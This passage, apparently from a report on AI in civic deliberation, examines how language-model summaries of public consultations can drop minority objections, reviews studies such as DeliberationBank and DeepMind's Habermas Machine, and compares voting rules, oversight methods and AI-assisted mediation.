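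This comparison is a little unfair to the government, since members of the public tend to write more like each other than like an official report. The headline exclusion rates of 16.9% and 15.3% are also less informative than they look. Mahajan counts a response as excluded if its score is more than one standard deviation below the average, and about 16% of cases in any bell-shaped distribution fall that far below it, however good the summary is.

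Low scores were much more common in some groups of responses than in others. Of 193 responses expressing distrust of technology and its oversight, 88% fell below the line, compared with none of the 503 responses about building public trust in AI. But sceptical responses didn't always score lower than supportive ones. Under 1% of a group sceptical about AI in education fell below the line, while half of a group that favoured transparency and regulation did. Short responses also tended to score lower, even after adjusting for other features of the writing.

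Mahajan also compared key phrases and found that around 80% of those in the summaries could be traced to the responses, but only 13% of the responses' key phrases on education, and 18% on trust, appeared in the summaries. Mahajan calls this inconsistent with good-faith compression. That seems too harsh, because the responses had more than 2,200 key phrases, too many to fit in six sentences. But the results show that a summary can draw most of its language from the public and still leave out most of what the public said.

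### Wording

The same Canadian report summarised 32 papers by a panel of experts. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) argues that the report softened their advice. Some experts wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and hurt Canadian firms. The government's version presented trust as a shared aim and largely left out the dispute over how to achieve it. Geist based his comparison partly on his own AI summaries, which could have exaggerated the disagreements. It's also hard to know how much of the softening came from the models, since officials wrote this way long before they used AI.

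Models do seem to have some tendency to soften what people say. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) found that AI summaries of people's life stories made events sound more positive than the people themselves had. Larger models didn't necessarily do better. In a consultation on closing a clinic, "you are cutting me off from my doctor" might become "residents value good access to health services". That sentence is true, but someone who supports the closure could just as easily say it.

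### The DeliberationBank study

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) is probably the fullest test of how well language models summarise public opinion. The researchers wrote ten questions on subjects such as tipping, tariffs and how AI has changed people's lives. For each question, 300 Americans gave an opinion in their own words. Five models then wrote 750 summaries, each covering a sample of these opinions.

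Another 4,500 people each wrote down their own view on one question and then judged a summary from 1 to 5 on four measures:

- **Representativeness:** how far the summary reflects the judge's own opinion.
- **Informativeness:** how much useful information it gives.
- **Neutrality:** whether it is balanced.
- **Policy approval:** whether the judge would approve of policymakers using it.

They also compared the summary with a second one. The resulting dataset of opinions and judgements is called DeliberationBank.

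The researchers wanted to score far more summaries than people could read, so they trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, on 80% of the human judgements. It takes a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts the scores that person would give, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then used it to test 18 models, each summarising between 10 and 300 opinions at a time. The models' average scores across the four measures ranged from 0.55 to 0.62.

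Scores improved as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that models make poor use of larger inputs. Another possibility is that the first 100 people may have already made most of the common arguments, and the next 200 mainly repeat them. Either way, a council can't assume that giving a model all 1,000 comments will produce a better summary than giving it 100. The main reason to include all 1,000 is to have a chance of catching rare arguments.

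#### Two kinds of minority

To see how rare opinions fared, the researchers collected 1,000 new answers to each of two questions, one on tariffs and one on AI, and had the models summarise each set of 1,000 together. They defined a minority in two ways. The first definition covered people who believed their opinion differed from that of most Americans. For the second, software compared each answer with the 20 most similar answers from people with the same stance or topic, and picked out the roughly 10% that differed most from their closest matches.

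Minority opinions generally got lower representativeness scores under both definitions of a minority. For people who saw themselves as a minority, the gap was as much as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For answers that software identified as unusual, it averaged 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly drawn groups of the same size had a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002, so the difference is related to the opinions themselves and not to the size of the groups.

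The two definitions picked out mostly different people, and less than 10% of those who met either definition met both. This is not far from chance, since two unrelated groups, each containing a tenth of the participants, would overlap by about 5% on this measure. One person wasn't sure what tariffs would do and felt alone in this, although many others had written the same. Another made the very unusual argument that tariffs help restart conversations about race, but didn't feel like a minority at all.

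The 20 residents might not count as a minority under either definition. They may assume that everybody knows about the clinic, and so not think of their opinion as unusual. Because all 20 make the same objection, each one's view would closely match 19 others, so the software might not classify any of them as outliers. An organiser who reads that a tool "preserves minority views" should ask how its makers decided who the minority was.

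#### How big the gaps are

One point on the five-point rating scale corresponds to 0.125 on the judge's scale. The largest gap, 0.08, is therefore about two-thirds of a rating point, and the average gap for unusual answers across all ten questions, 0.036, is just under a third of a point. The largest gap is also slightly bigger than the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models.

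Very different situations can also produce the same average. A gap of 0.08 could mean that the summary covered every minority opinion slightly less well, or that it covered four-fifths of them as well as anyone else's and dropped the rest, whose ratings fell from 4 to 1. The second would be much worse, but the published averages don't show which happened.

The 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But the gap for unusual answers was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model, from the smallest to GPT-5, so greater capability alone may not close it. Changing the instructions might help more, because the researchers asked only for an overall summary of the comments and didn't tell the models to look for rare objections. An organiser could ask for these explicitly, and the test is worth repeating with such a request.

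### Why a second model is a weak check

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* gives councils good reasons not to rely on another language model to grade the summary, even though doing so is cheap and takes seconds. The researchers gave ordinary language models the same instructions as the human judges and compared their scores. The correlation with human judgements stayed below 0.4 on every measure, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. At 0.4, a model's scores would account for about 16% of the variation in people's scores. GPT-5 reached 0.42 on representativeness when given five worked examples, but did worse on the other measures.

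DeliberationJudge, which the researchers had trained for this purpose, reached a correlation of about 0.48. Its correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.23 on two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible work, and a local plan would also be a new question for it.

Some of the mismatch probably comes from the human scores, since each reflects one person's opinion and two people with similar views might well have disagreed about the same summary. DeliberationJudge was also better at ranking models than at predicting individual scores, and ranking matters more for a benchmark. But the council needs to know whether this particular summary left out these 20 people, and the graders are bad at that sort of individual judgement.

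This also affects how reliable the minority gaps are, because they come from DeliberationJudge's scores and not from people's. A judge that predicts imperfectly tends to give scores close to the average, so the real gaps could be larger. But it might also give unusual opinions low scores just because its training data contained few like them. The random control doesn't rule this out, since random groups contain mostly ordinary opinions.

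Older automatic measures, which compare the text of the summary with that of the source, have a more basic problem. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) illustrates it with an invented debate about office spending. John wants more money for doughnuts, Paul thinks this is a waste, and Ringo would prefer pastries. The table shows how four summaries score on BERTScore, a widely used measure of similarity in meaning.

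| Summary | Compared with the whole debate | Compared speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's views swapped | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The usual comparison scores a summary that leaves out Ringo higher than an accurate paraphrase. Comparing speaker by speaker correctly scores the paraphrase higher, but only slightly.

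### Who gets left out of a debate

Cunningham and colleagues applied the speaker-by-speaker method to 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. Five models summarised each debate in several ways. A separate model then tried to reconstruct what every speaker had said from each summary, and the researchers compared each reconstruction with the original speech. Human experts checked a sample and found 96% of the reconstructions in it accurate.

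This method can separate omission from misrepresentation. One score measures how much of the speech appears in the summary, and another measures how much of what the summary attributes to the speaker is supported by the speech. The partisan differences were mainly in the first score. Summaries covered speeches by left-of-centre parties more completely than speeches by other parties, most clearly with the Claude models. The summaries seemed to omit what right-of-centre speakers said more than they distorted it.

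There are two reasons for caution. The researchers gave a summary full marks for accuracy on any speaker it left out entirely, which makes the bias look more like omission and less like distortion. The analysis adjusts for when people spoke, but not for what their speeches were like. If left-of-centre members made more concrete proposals, for example, a fair summary might include more of their material.

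Speaking order often affected the summaries more than party did. When the models summarised a debate in one go, the Claude models favoured early speakers, while two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, favoured the last ones and left out many in the middle. GPT-5 showed little of this bias. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention made no significant difference.

Summarising in stages reduced the effect of speaking order in all five models. The model first summarised each speech separately under fixed headings: the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments and any proposals. In the fuller version, it then combined the material under each heading before writing the final summary. In the Claude models and GPT-5, people in the middle gained while the very first speakers lost a little. Partisan differences remained, and in Phi-4 they became visible only once its summaries covered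 the middle of the debate.

The summaries also covered speakers of less widely used languages less accurately, even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. Summarising in stages did little to fix this either.

The DeliberationBank researchers also looked for an order effect and found none when GPT-5 mini and a Qwen model summarised up to 1,000 comments. This contradicts the parliamentary study less than it seems to, because the comments were much shorter than the speeches, the summaries didn't have to name anyone, and GPT-5 was the least affected model in that study. For the local plan, an organiser can easily test for an order effect by shuffling the comments and running the summary again. If the clinic appears in only one version, the order matters.

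### An accurate summary without the clinic

Suppose the tool's summary for the council includes this passage: "Most residents support the plan. The main concerns are parking, deliveries and the effect on local shops. Some residents also asked the council to consider accessibility." It reads well and every sentence is true. A checker who looked for the source of each claim would find plenty of supporting comments.

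The objection could have disappeared without any major error. Suppose the speech recognition garbled two of the 20 comments, and the model filed 11 of the others under accessibility, four under health services and three under traffic. Accessibility also included 50 requests for lower kerbs and better lighting. No theme would then be mainly about the clinic. Accessibility would be large enough to include in the summary, but its most typical comment would be about kerbs.

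Lack of space is a weak reason to leave this out. Two pages hold about 1,000 words, so a 2% share would be 20 words, and "Twenty residents said that closing the road would cut off the only step-free route to the clinic" takes 17. The share of residents who raised the point is also a poor guide to how much space it deserves, because someone can go to the street and check the claim. If it's true, it would matter even if only one resident had mentioned it.

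The loss would barely change the score from a grader that averages over all residents. If the 20 objectors' ratings fell from 4 to 1 and nobody else's changed, the average representativeness score would drop by less than 0.01. A later section discusses whether a human reviewer would notice the loss.

### What to ask for

On Reboot Democracy's blog, Beth Noveck argues that AI summaries of public input should be faithful to what people said, preserve disagreement, and let readers trace claims to the evidence (*Democracy's Compression Problem*, 2026). An organiser can turn these aims into four fairly concrete requirements for whoever supplies the summary.

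The most important is a report of coverage by group. Software can score how close each comment is to the nearest sentence in the summary, as Mahajan did, and average the scores by neighbourhood, language, discussion table and position on the plan. Random groups of the same size provide a baseline. A low score is a reason to read the comments, but it doesn't prove that the summary is unfair, because a good generalisation can also score low. Averages by neighbourhood would probably miss the clinic, so staff should also read the lowest-scoring individual comments.

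Tools designed to find omissions could shorten that reading. Lin's detector learned from doctors' summaries which sentences in a patient's notes they tend to include, and it lists any that are missing from an AI summary. It costs between 3 and 13 cents per summary. A version trained on old consultation reports might learn to ignore rare objections if those reports left them out. Karkehabadi and colleagues change one fact in the source, such as "clinic" to "library", and use a language model to measure how much less likely the existing summary becomes. If the likelihood hardly changes, the summary probably doesn't cover that fact. But someone has to think of a fact before they can test whether the summary omits it.

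Organisers should also insist on traceable quotations. In VoicesView, every claim in a summary links to the full comment and the video of the person making it, so readers can catch transcription errors and slanted wording. Yan and colleagues instruct the model to support every claim with a comment and to flag when there isn't enough evidence. Most of the 72 residents who tried the tool opened comments on all four suggested topics, so people will use such links, at least in a paid study.

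Links of this kind lead only from the summary to the comments. VoicesView bases each summary on ten comments, and a reader cannot tell from the summary what the hundreds of others contain. For the local plan, the organiser should also ask for a list of all 1,000 comments, each with the summary sentence that covers it, if there is one. The organiser should first read the comments that no sentence covers.

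Claims like "most residents" and "some residents" need counts beside them, and a separate step should do the counting. Yan and colleagues had two small open models estimate how common a topic was from the comments returned by a search. The estimates were off by 51 percentage points on average, presumably because a search for housing returns mostly comments about housing. With a random sample of comments already labelled by topic, the error fell to 9 points. Even when the researchers put the correct figure in the instructions, the error was 7 points, partly because one model sometimes replaced the figure with its own. Stronger models would probably copy the figure correctly, but there is still no reason to have them estimate it.

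Publishing the comments lets outsiders count for themselves. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* includes a keyword count of the government's data. Its journalists also asked how the ministry had weighted the responses, but the ministry's spokesperson didn't comment on that. Keyword counts are crude, since a search for "clinic" misses everyone who wrote "my doctor", but they would quickly show that "clinic" appears in the comments and not in the summary.

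Finally, the summary should report disagreement, including the reasons on each side. VoicesView's instructions require the model to describe conflicts between comments and cite both sides. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) suggests checking this by mapping the arguments for and against each proposal in the debate and comparing them with those in the summary. The organiser can also run two or three different models and have a person read the comments they sort differently, as Najera and colleagues recommend. Besides the fact that most residents favoured the road closure and some opposed it, the council needs to know that 20 people said it would cut them off from the clinic, and whether any supporter suggested another step-free way to get there.

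## Drafting statements of common ground

A summary should report what people said, so a checker can compare it with their comments. A group statement is harder to check, because a good one may contain an idea that nobody put forward. *habermas machine*, an explainer on the online forum LessWrong, describes a session in which five people considered whether voting should be compulsory. The AI drafted a statement that mostly opposed fines and suggested that the government find other ways to raise turnout, an idea none of the five had proposed. A summary shouldn't add ideas, but mediators normally do, often usefully, and the statement should be judged by whether the group really accepts it.

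### Inside the Habermas Machine

The five were using the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind research system. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) call it a "caucus mediator", which consults each person privately and then makes a proposal to the whole group. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

| Step | Who does it | What participants see |
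|---|---|---|
| 1. Write an opinion of 10 to 200 words | Each participant, in private | Their own opinion |
| 2. Draft 16 candidate statements | A language model | Nothing |
| 3. Predict how each person would rank the 16 | A second, smaller model | Nothing |
| 4. Hold a simulated election with the predicted rankings | Software | The winner only |
| 5. Rank four winners from separate runs of steps 2 to 4 | Participants | All four |
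| 6. Criticise the statement that wins this real vote | Each participant, in private | The statement and their own critique |
| 7. Repeat steps 2 to 4, now using the critiques | Models and software | The new winners only |
| 8. Rank the revised statements | Participants | All of them |
| 9. Choose between the first winner and the revised one | Participants | Both |

Participants write the opinions and critiques and cast three votes. But before the first vote, the software uses predicted votes to narrow 64 drafts to four. *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, recommends a similar process to people who work in health communication and praises it for keeping human decisions central. That's fair for the votes people cast themselves, but the software eliminates most of the options before anyone votes.

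The simulated election depends on how well the smaller model predicts a person's preferences from one paragraph. Tessler and colleagues trained this model on real rankings. It scores each draft for each person. If draft A scores *a* and draft B scores *b*, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is e^a / (e^a + e^b), which is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% when A leads by one point.

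In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly people endorsed the statements. They also warn that the model may predict votes less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or have trouble explaining their views. Such people could lose the simulated election because of votes they would never have cast. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions, and having the system ask a clarifying question when a prediction is uncertain. Organisers can also test for this problem without collecting more data, because participants already rank four of the drafts. They can compare these rankings with the predicted ones and see whether the errors are larger for some groups.

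An election among the drafts can't add a point that none of them contains. The 2024 system prevented duplicate drafts but had no mechanism for making the drafts cover different views. If all 64 drafts leave out the clinic, the resident who raised it can restore it only through her critique.

### The choice of voting rule

Suppose five residents discuss the road closure. Statement A supports closing the road, and statement B supports closing it once there is another step-free route to the clinic. The model predicts how much each resident would approve of each statement, on a scale from 1 to 7.

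| | Four residents | The clinic user | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 7 each | 1 | 29 | 1 |
| Statement B | 5 each | 4 | 24 | 4 |

If the software adds up the scores, A wins by 29 to 24. If it compares the two head to head, A wins by four votes to one. If it protects the least satisfied person, B wins. The predictions are the same each time, so a participant who sees only the winning statement can't tell that a different rule would have chosen the other one.

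Adding scores and counting rankings can also give different results. If the four residents gave A 5.5 instead of 7, its total would fall to 23 and B would win on points. A would still win four to one on rankings, which ignore how strongly people feel. Designers have a reason to ignore strength of feeling, because one person's 7 may not mean the same as another's, and people could gain influence by exaggerating.

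The Habermas Machine ranks statements by the Schulze rule in both its simulated and real elections. A statement that beats every other one head to head always wins. If there is no such statement (for example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), the rule compares chains of head-to-head wins and judges each chain by its weakest win. The designers chose the rule partly because it keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

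In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object that this rule lets even a slight majority override a minority. They imagine a model that writes 100 drafts, of which 99 are neutral and one insults a minority. If voters see no difference among the neutral drafts and slightly more than half prefer the insulting one, the insulting draft wins.

Their alternative, based on the proportional veto core, an idea from the 1980s, gives every group veto power in proportion to its size. A group can block a draft if the share of possible drafts that all its members prefer to it is larger than the share of participants outside the group. If there were five participants, any one of them could block a draft if she preferred more than 80% of the possible drafts to it. With 16 drafts, she could block her three least favourite.

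A proportional veto gives much less protection to 20 residents out of 1,000. They make up 2% of the group, so they could block only the 2% of drafts they like least. If half of all possible drafts leave out the clinic, nearly all of those could still be chosen. The veto therefore protects a very small minority from an outrageous statement, but it hardly helps them prevent a common omission.

Even this protection takes a lot of sampling. Chooi and colleagues approximate the veto by sampling some drafts and asking some voters which draft in a set they like least. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of drafts sampled and the number of questions asked must both grow with 1/ε², where ε is the margin of error. Protecting a 2% group at all requires ε below 0.02, which means on the order of 2,500 drafts and 2,500 questions.

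In the tests, the Schulze rule sometimes chose statements that fell well short of the veto standard. Language models that wrote a common-ground statement directly did well, except when they were poorly matched to the population. However, ChatGPT generated both the statements and the voters' preferences, so the tests show how the rules behave but not how a real minority would react.

Organisers can also write a voting rule into a language model's prompt. The prompt in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) instructs the model to label each opinion as agreeing, disagreeing or unclear, count the labels, and treat the consensus as agreement if more than half agree. An organiser can at least read this rule and object to it. If the prompt only asks for "a fair consensus statement", nobody knows which rule the model applies or whether it applies the same rule each time.

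After a real vote, an organiser can recount the rankings and approval ratings under several rules in a few minutes. If the winner changes, the group should see both statements and choose between them.

### What the 2024 experiments found

Tessler and colleagues tested the machine in 2023 with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Groups of up to five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The underlying models date from 2022 and are far weaker than current ones.

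The best-known result is that participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's by 56% to 44%. The researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators had some training in writing group statements and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay, but they weren't professionals.

This is a modest lead over amateurs, and only on first drafts, since neither the mediators nor the AI received critiques in this test. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.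 The AI's clearest advantage is probably speed, because it took seconds and the mediators took several minutes.

The critiques seem to be worth the extra time. In the main experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64% to 68% of cases. People might favour whatever they worked on last, so the researchers had another 50 groups write critiques and then rank revisions that took the critiques into account against revisions that ignored them. The groups ranked the revisions that used their critiques higher.

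Groups also became less divided. The researchers scored each group by subtracting the percentage of members on one side of a question from the percentage on the other, so a group split three to two scores 20 and one split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points. One person changing sides moves the score of a group of five by 40 points, so the rise equals roughly one net change of side in every five discussions. Participants reported no change of view in 60% of cases.

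In 75 comparison groups, people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not change. Reading other people's views is therefore not enough to increase agreement. But these groups never talked, so the comparison doesn't show that the AI does better than an ordinary discussion. With a mediator, groups converged by a similar amount when a human's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than whether the AI or a person writes the draft.

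#### How minorities fared

The researchers defined the minority as the people on the less popular side of the question. They turned the opinions and statements into embeddings, placed them on a line from "no" to "yes", and estimated the weight of each side's opinions in the group statement. Minorities made up 29% of members on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in those revised after the critiques, which is about a quarter more than their share of the group.

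People still tended to move towards the majority. The majority side grew in 29% to 32% of discussions that began with a disagreement, and the minority side grew in 20% to 26%. A statement can make concessions to a minority and still persuade some of its members to give up their position. In the session on compulsory voting, four of the five participants ended up against fines. The fifth still disagreed, and had stopped taking part by the second round.

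A line from "no" to "yes" also can't show whether a statement includes anyone's reasons. A resident who supports the plan but wants to keep her route to the clinic would count as part of the majority, and an organiser would learn nothing about her from the weight of 0.36. People could also game the process. If critiques pull the revision towards the people who write them, someone who quite likes the first draft may complain to get an even better one. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine relies on people being sincere, and recommend testing it with people who try to manipulate it.

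#### The virtual citizens' assembly

The researchers also recruited 200 people who matched the UK population by age, ethnicity, region and other characteristics. They met online for three one-hour sessions and, in small groups, used the machine to discuss nine questions. Unlike members of a normal assembly, they heard from no experts. On five of the questions, opinion moved in a consistent direction. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, for example, and support for encouraging national pride rose from 42% to 57%. Views on Brexit did not change.

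We would expect shifts like these from either good deliberation or steering. Tessler and colleagues looked for steering by testing whether groups moved further towards "yes" when the AI's statements leaned that way. The estimated relationship was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). They take this as evidence against bias in the AI, but the result doesn't rule out a moderate effect. Every group in the assembly used the machine, so there was no comparison like the one that revealed the shift in the charity experiment.

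### Dynamic Deliberation

*Beyond Moderation* describes an experiment by Stanford researchers in which the participants do talk to each other. In "Dynamic Deliberation", people discuss a subject online in rounds. Between rounds, an AI writes consensus statements for them to vote on and proposes points for the next round to focus on. Participants preferred these conversations and their outcomes, and the conversations were more nuanced. The effects were strongest among people who started with the most extreme views. This is encouraging, because a process aimed at consensus could easily put them off.

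The proposed focal points probably give the AI more influence than the statements do. People can vote down a statement, but they may not notice that a topic has dropped off the agenda. The AI chooses points that refine and extend areas of emerging consensus, so an objection from one resident in fifty would not qualify. An organiser could let participants vote on the next topic, or reserve one slot in each round for the most serious unanswered objection.

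The technique is part of the DELiberationIO platform, which Washington, D.C. used in 2025 for discussions of AI in education and a public session on AI in government. The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025) reports the city technology office's main conclusion, that citizens want AI to facilitate their dealings with government. People who dislike AI may be less willing to join an AI-assisted discussion about it, so this conclusion may not reflect the views of citizens generally. One of the project's leaders told the newspaper that the team was still building the platform and wanted to study real policy questions so that more would be at stake.

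### The dispute over consensus

Some critics think it is a mistake to use AI to produce agreement, however well it works. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help people deliberate but questions what kind of agreement a "generator of consensus" would produce. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, explains that the objection draws on Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher after whom DeepMind named the system. On this reading, Habermas thinks an honest discussion requires people to be open to agreement, but not to reach it.

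Palomo Hernández makes a similar point in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* and adds that the machine cannot end a discussion by finding that the participants' positions are irreconcilable.

DeepMind's researchers reply that common ground doesn't have to mean a shared opinion. People may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest outputs of the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y".

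This is a good answer about the text, but it doesn't address the voting. A ranked vote on four statements always produces a winner, even if everybody dislikes all four. The system asks people how strongly they endorse each statement, so an organiser could publish those ratings next to the winning text. Adding "none of these" to the ballot would be even simpler.

#### Bland wording

A statement can also win approval by having little content. "Residents want a safe street and good access to local services" would probably get close to 100% support from people on both sides of the road closure. Tessler and colleagues accept that optimising for endorsement in large groups might produce short, bland statements. In their groups of five, the outside raters found the AI's statements more informative than the human ones. This is reassuring, but it is much easier to find something specific that five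 people can all accept than something 1,000 can.

High approval alone is a poor measure of a statement's quality. An organiser could also ask participants what the council should do differently because of the statement. If supporters and opponents of the closure both approve of it but each think it backs their side, the group hasn't found common ground.

#### People who never meet

*Computation and Deliberation*, a BLOG@CACM post by the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra, objects that people who only write to a machine aren't really deliberating, because friction between people helps them understand each other's values. The 2024 experiments didn't measure whether participants came to respect or trust one another more.

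Tessler and colleagues concede in 2026 that private mediation may do little for trust and empathy. They argue in its defence that people can be more honest when nobody is watching, and that online methods can include many people who would never get to take part in person. They also report that participants in the 2024 experiments usually felt they had influenced the result and almost never felt unwanted pressure.

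How much this matters depends on the purpose. Neighbours who will still share a street after the decision may need to hear each other out, and parties to a legal or peace mediation may have to cooperate for years. It matters less when the goal is a paragraph to send to a council. The two methods are also easy to combine. Residents could talk at their tables first and then write their opinions and critiques in private, which would let someone who kept quiet at the table contribute.

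Sætra also worries about how neutral the machine seems. Participants rated its statements as less biased than those of the human mediators, and people who trust a text tend to examine it less. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a related concern in a letter to *Science*. According to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, they suspect that trust in the machine may come from misunderstanding design choices such as the ranking method. Researchers could test this by explaining the voting rule to half of the participants, with an example like the one about the clinic, and comparing the two groups' ratings.

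#### Politics in the design

Palomo Hernández argues that design choices like these are political even if the designers regard them as technical. In the experiments, a language model wrote the discussion questions from examples supplied by the researchers, who then removed questions they thought would provoke offensive comments. The participants had no say in what they discussed. This is a fair criticism of the experiments but not necessarily of the tool, as Palomo Hernández acknowledges, because organisers can bring their own question. The organisers then have the same power over the discussion, since "Should we close the road?" and "How can we make the street safer?" would lead to quite different statements.

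Palomo Hernández also describes the machine's standard of fairness as utilitarian, meaning that it maximises total satisfaction. This description fits a 2022 predecessor, which added up predicted approval, better than the 2024 version, which counts rankings. Chooi and colleagues' criticism that the system favours majorities is more accurate.

The objection with the clearest practical consequence is that the machine collects views from individuals one at a time and leaves out the associations, unions and parties that usually speak for people in politics. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, extend this criticism to the use of AI in citizens' assemblies. A local disability group might well have spotted the clinic problem the day the council published its plan. An organiser could invite such a group to comment on the draft statement,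 but the procedure has no step for it.

### Reporting disagreement as a result

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports using AI in deliberation, but calls for tools that encourage constructive disagreement and don't push groups into a premature or false consensus.

The simplest option is to require the statement to record disagreement as well as agreement. For the local plan, it might read: "We agree that the street is dangerous for children. Most of us want to close it to cars. Twenty of us say this would cut off the only step-free route to the clinic, and we have not agreed on what to do about that." Everybody, including the 20, could endorse this, and the council would know what it still has to decide.

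Zaghouani proposes requiring every draft to include a "tension" line that names unresolved conflicts, at least one criticism from a minority, and links from each clause to the contributions behind it. To test a link, the software would remove the linked contributions and write the statement again. If the clause still appears, it probably came from somewhere else.

Under Zaghouani's design, participants could challenge any clause that misrepresented them. Each person would get 3 + 2(1 − *p*) challenges per round, where *p* is their group's share of participants, so people from smaller groups would get more. A member of a 2% group would have about five and a member of a 90% group about three. Participants would also have to ratify the final text. Zaghouani has not tested the design.

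Another option is to publish several statements. *Habermolt* (2026), which proposes AI representatives that deliberate in people's place, describes methods for choosing a set of statements that represents opinions proportionally. It also contrasts the Habermas Machine with Polis, which maps disagreement. A set can give a minority its own statement without requiring anyone else to agree with it. But with ten statements for 1,000 people, each would stand for about 100. A minority of 20 would have a proportional claim to a statement only if the set contained about 50, which is far too many for a two-page report.

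Proportional methods therefore share the weakness of the proportional veto here, because both depend on how many people hold a view. A line for unresolved objections would suit the clinic case better, provided that an objection needs no minimum number of supporters to be included.

### Checking a statement drawn from 1,000 opinions

In a group of five, anyone can read all the opinions and judge whether the statement reflects them. Opinions in the experiments averaged 65 words, so 1,000 of them would come to 65,000 words. One person could read those in a day or so, but could hardly keep them all in mind while judging the statement. It would be difficult even to check that someone had expressed every opinion the statement relies on.

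In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues treat this as a case of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on tasks that are too big or too hard for people to check directly. They suggest having a second AI criticise the statement, since earlier research found that people notice more flaws in a summary with such help. They also suggest splitting the task into parts small enough for people to check.

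In one example, 1,000 residents discuss a local issue at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine drafts a statement for each table. It then treats each table as a participant, combining the tables' statements in ten clusters of ten, and finally combines the ten cluster statements into one. This produces 111 statements, each based on only ten shorter texts. A resident can compare her table's statement with the ten opinions behind it, and anyone can trace the final statement back through the cluster and table statements.

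This would make the loss of the clinic much easier to notice. If the seating is random, the 20 objectors sit at about 18 different tables, nearly always as the only objector there. Each can check a short text about a conversation they took part in, and complain while there's still time to change it.

But it also means the objection can be dropped at three stages. At the table, a lone objector is one person in ten. Even if all 18 tables include the clinic in their statements, only about two of the ten tables in a typical cluster would mention it, and the objection could be dropped there or at the top level. If the voting rule follows the majority at every stage, the objection will probably be dropped at the first.

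Combining majorities in stages can also distort the overall result. Suppose 1,000 residents are choosing between two positions, and a bare majority decides each stage. A position needs six of ten people to win a table, six of ten tables to win a cluster, and six of ten clusters to win the final statement. It could therefore prevail with 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 supporters. The Habermas Machine looks for compromises, so the effect should usually be smaller, but the risk is a good reason to have all 1,000 residents vote on the final statement rather than rely only on the statements from their tables.

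An organiser can reduce the other risk by passing a list of unresolved objections up through the stages alongside the statements. Software can merge duplicates and count how many tables raised each objection, as long as it keeps links to the original comments and never drops an entry because few tables raised it. The final text would then come with a note that 18 tables had raised the route to the clinic.

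Tessler and colleagues present staged aggregation as a promising idea that still needs testing in practice. One inexpensive test would randomly reassign the same 1,000 written opinions to new tables and rerun the process with predicted votes. If the final statement changes much, it depends partly on who shared a table.

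## Mediating disputes between parties

Suppose a builder claims £40,000 for refitting a café. The owner says the work was late and the floor is uneven, and offers £15,000. In mediation, each can refuse any deal, but each has something to lose by speaking openly. If the owner learns that the builder can't pay next month's wages, he can wait for her to lower her price.

Mediators deal with this by meeting each side alone in sessions called caucuses. The builder can explain her cash problem there, and the mediator can look for a deal that solves it without telling the owner why. Neither side should learn the other's secrets, and outsiders, including the company that supplies the software and a court if the talks fail, shouldn't learn what either side said. Rules differ on whether everything in a caucus is secret by default or only what the party asks the mediator to keep back, so the mediator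 should settle this before the first caucus.

A mediated settlement has authority because both parties agreed to it. For that agreement to mean much, each party has to know what they are giving up, what would happen if they refused, and what part software played. The weaker side is also less able to refuse. A builder who needs money by Friday may accept a poor offer from an owner with savings and a solicitor. If a supplier designs an AI mediator to maximise settlements, the easiest way for it to get one is often to press the party more likely to give in.

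### Telling parties what their case is worth

A facilitative mediator helps the parties talk, for example by asking the owner which defects have driven customers away. An evaluative mediator also gives an opinion on how strong each case is or what a court would probably award. Many parties want this opinion and human mediators often give it, but an AI mediator comes closest to ruling on the dispute when it does so.

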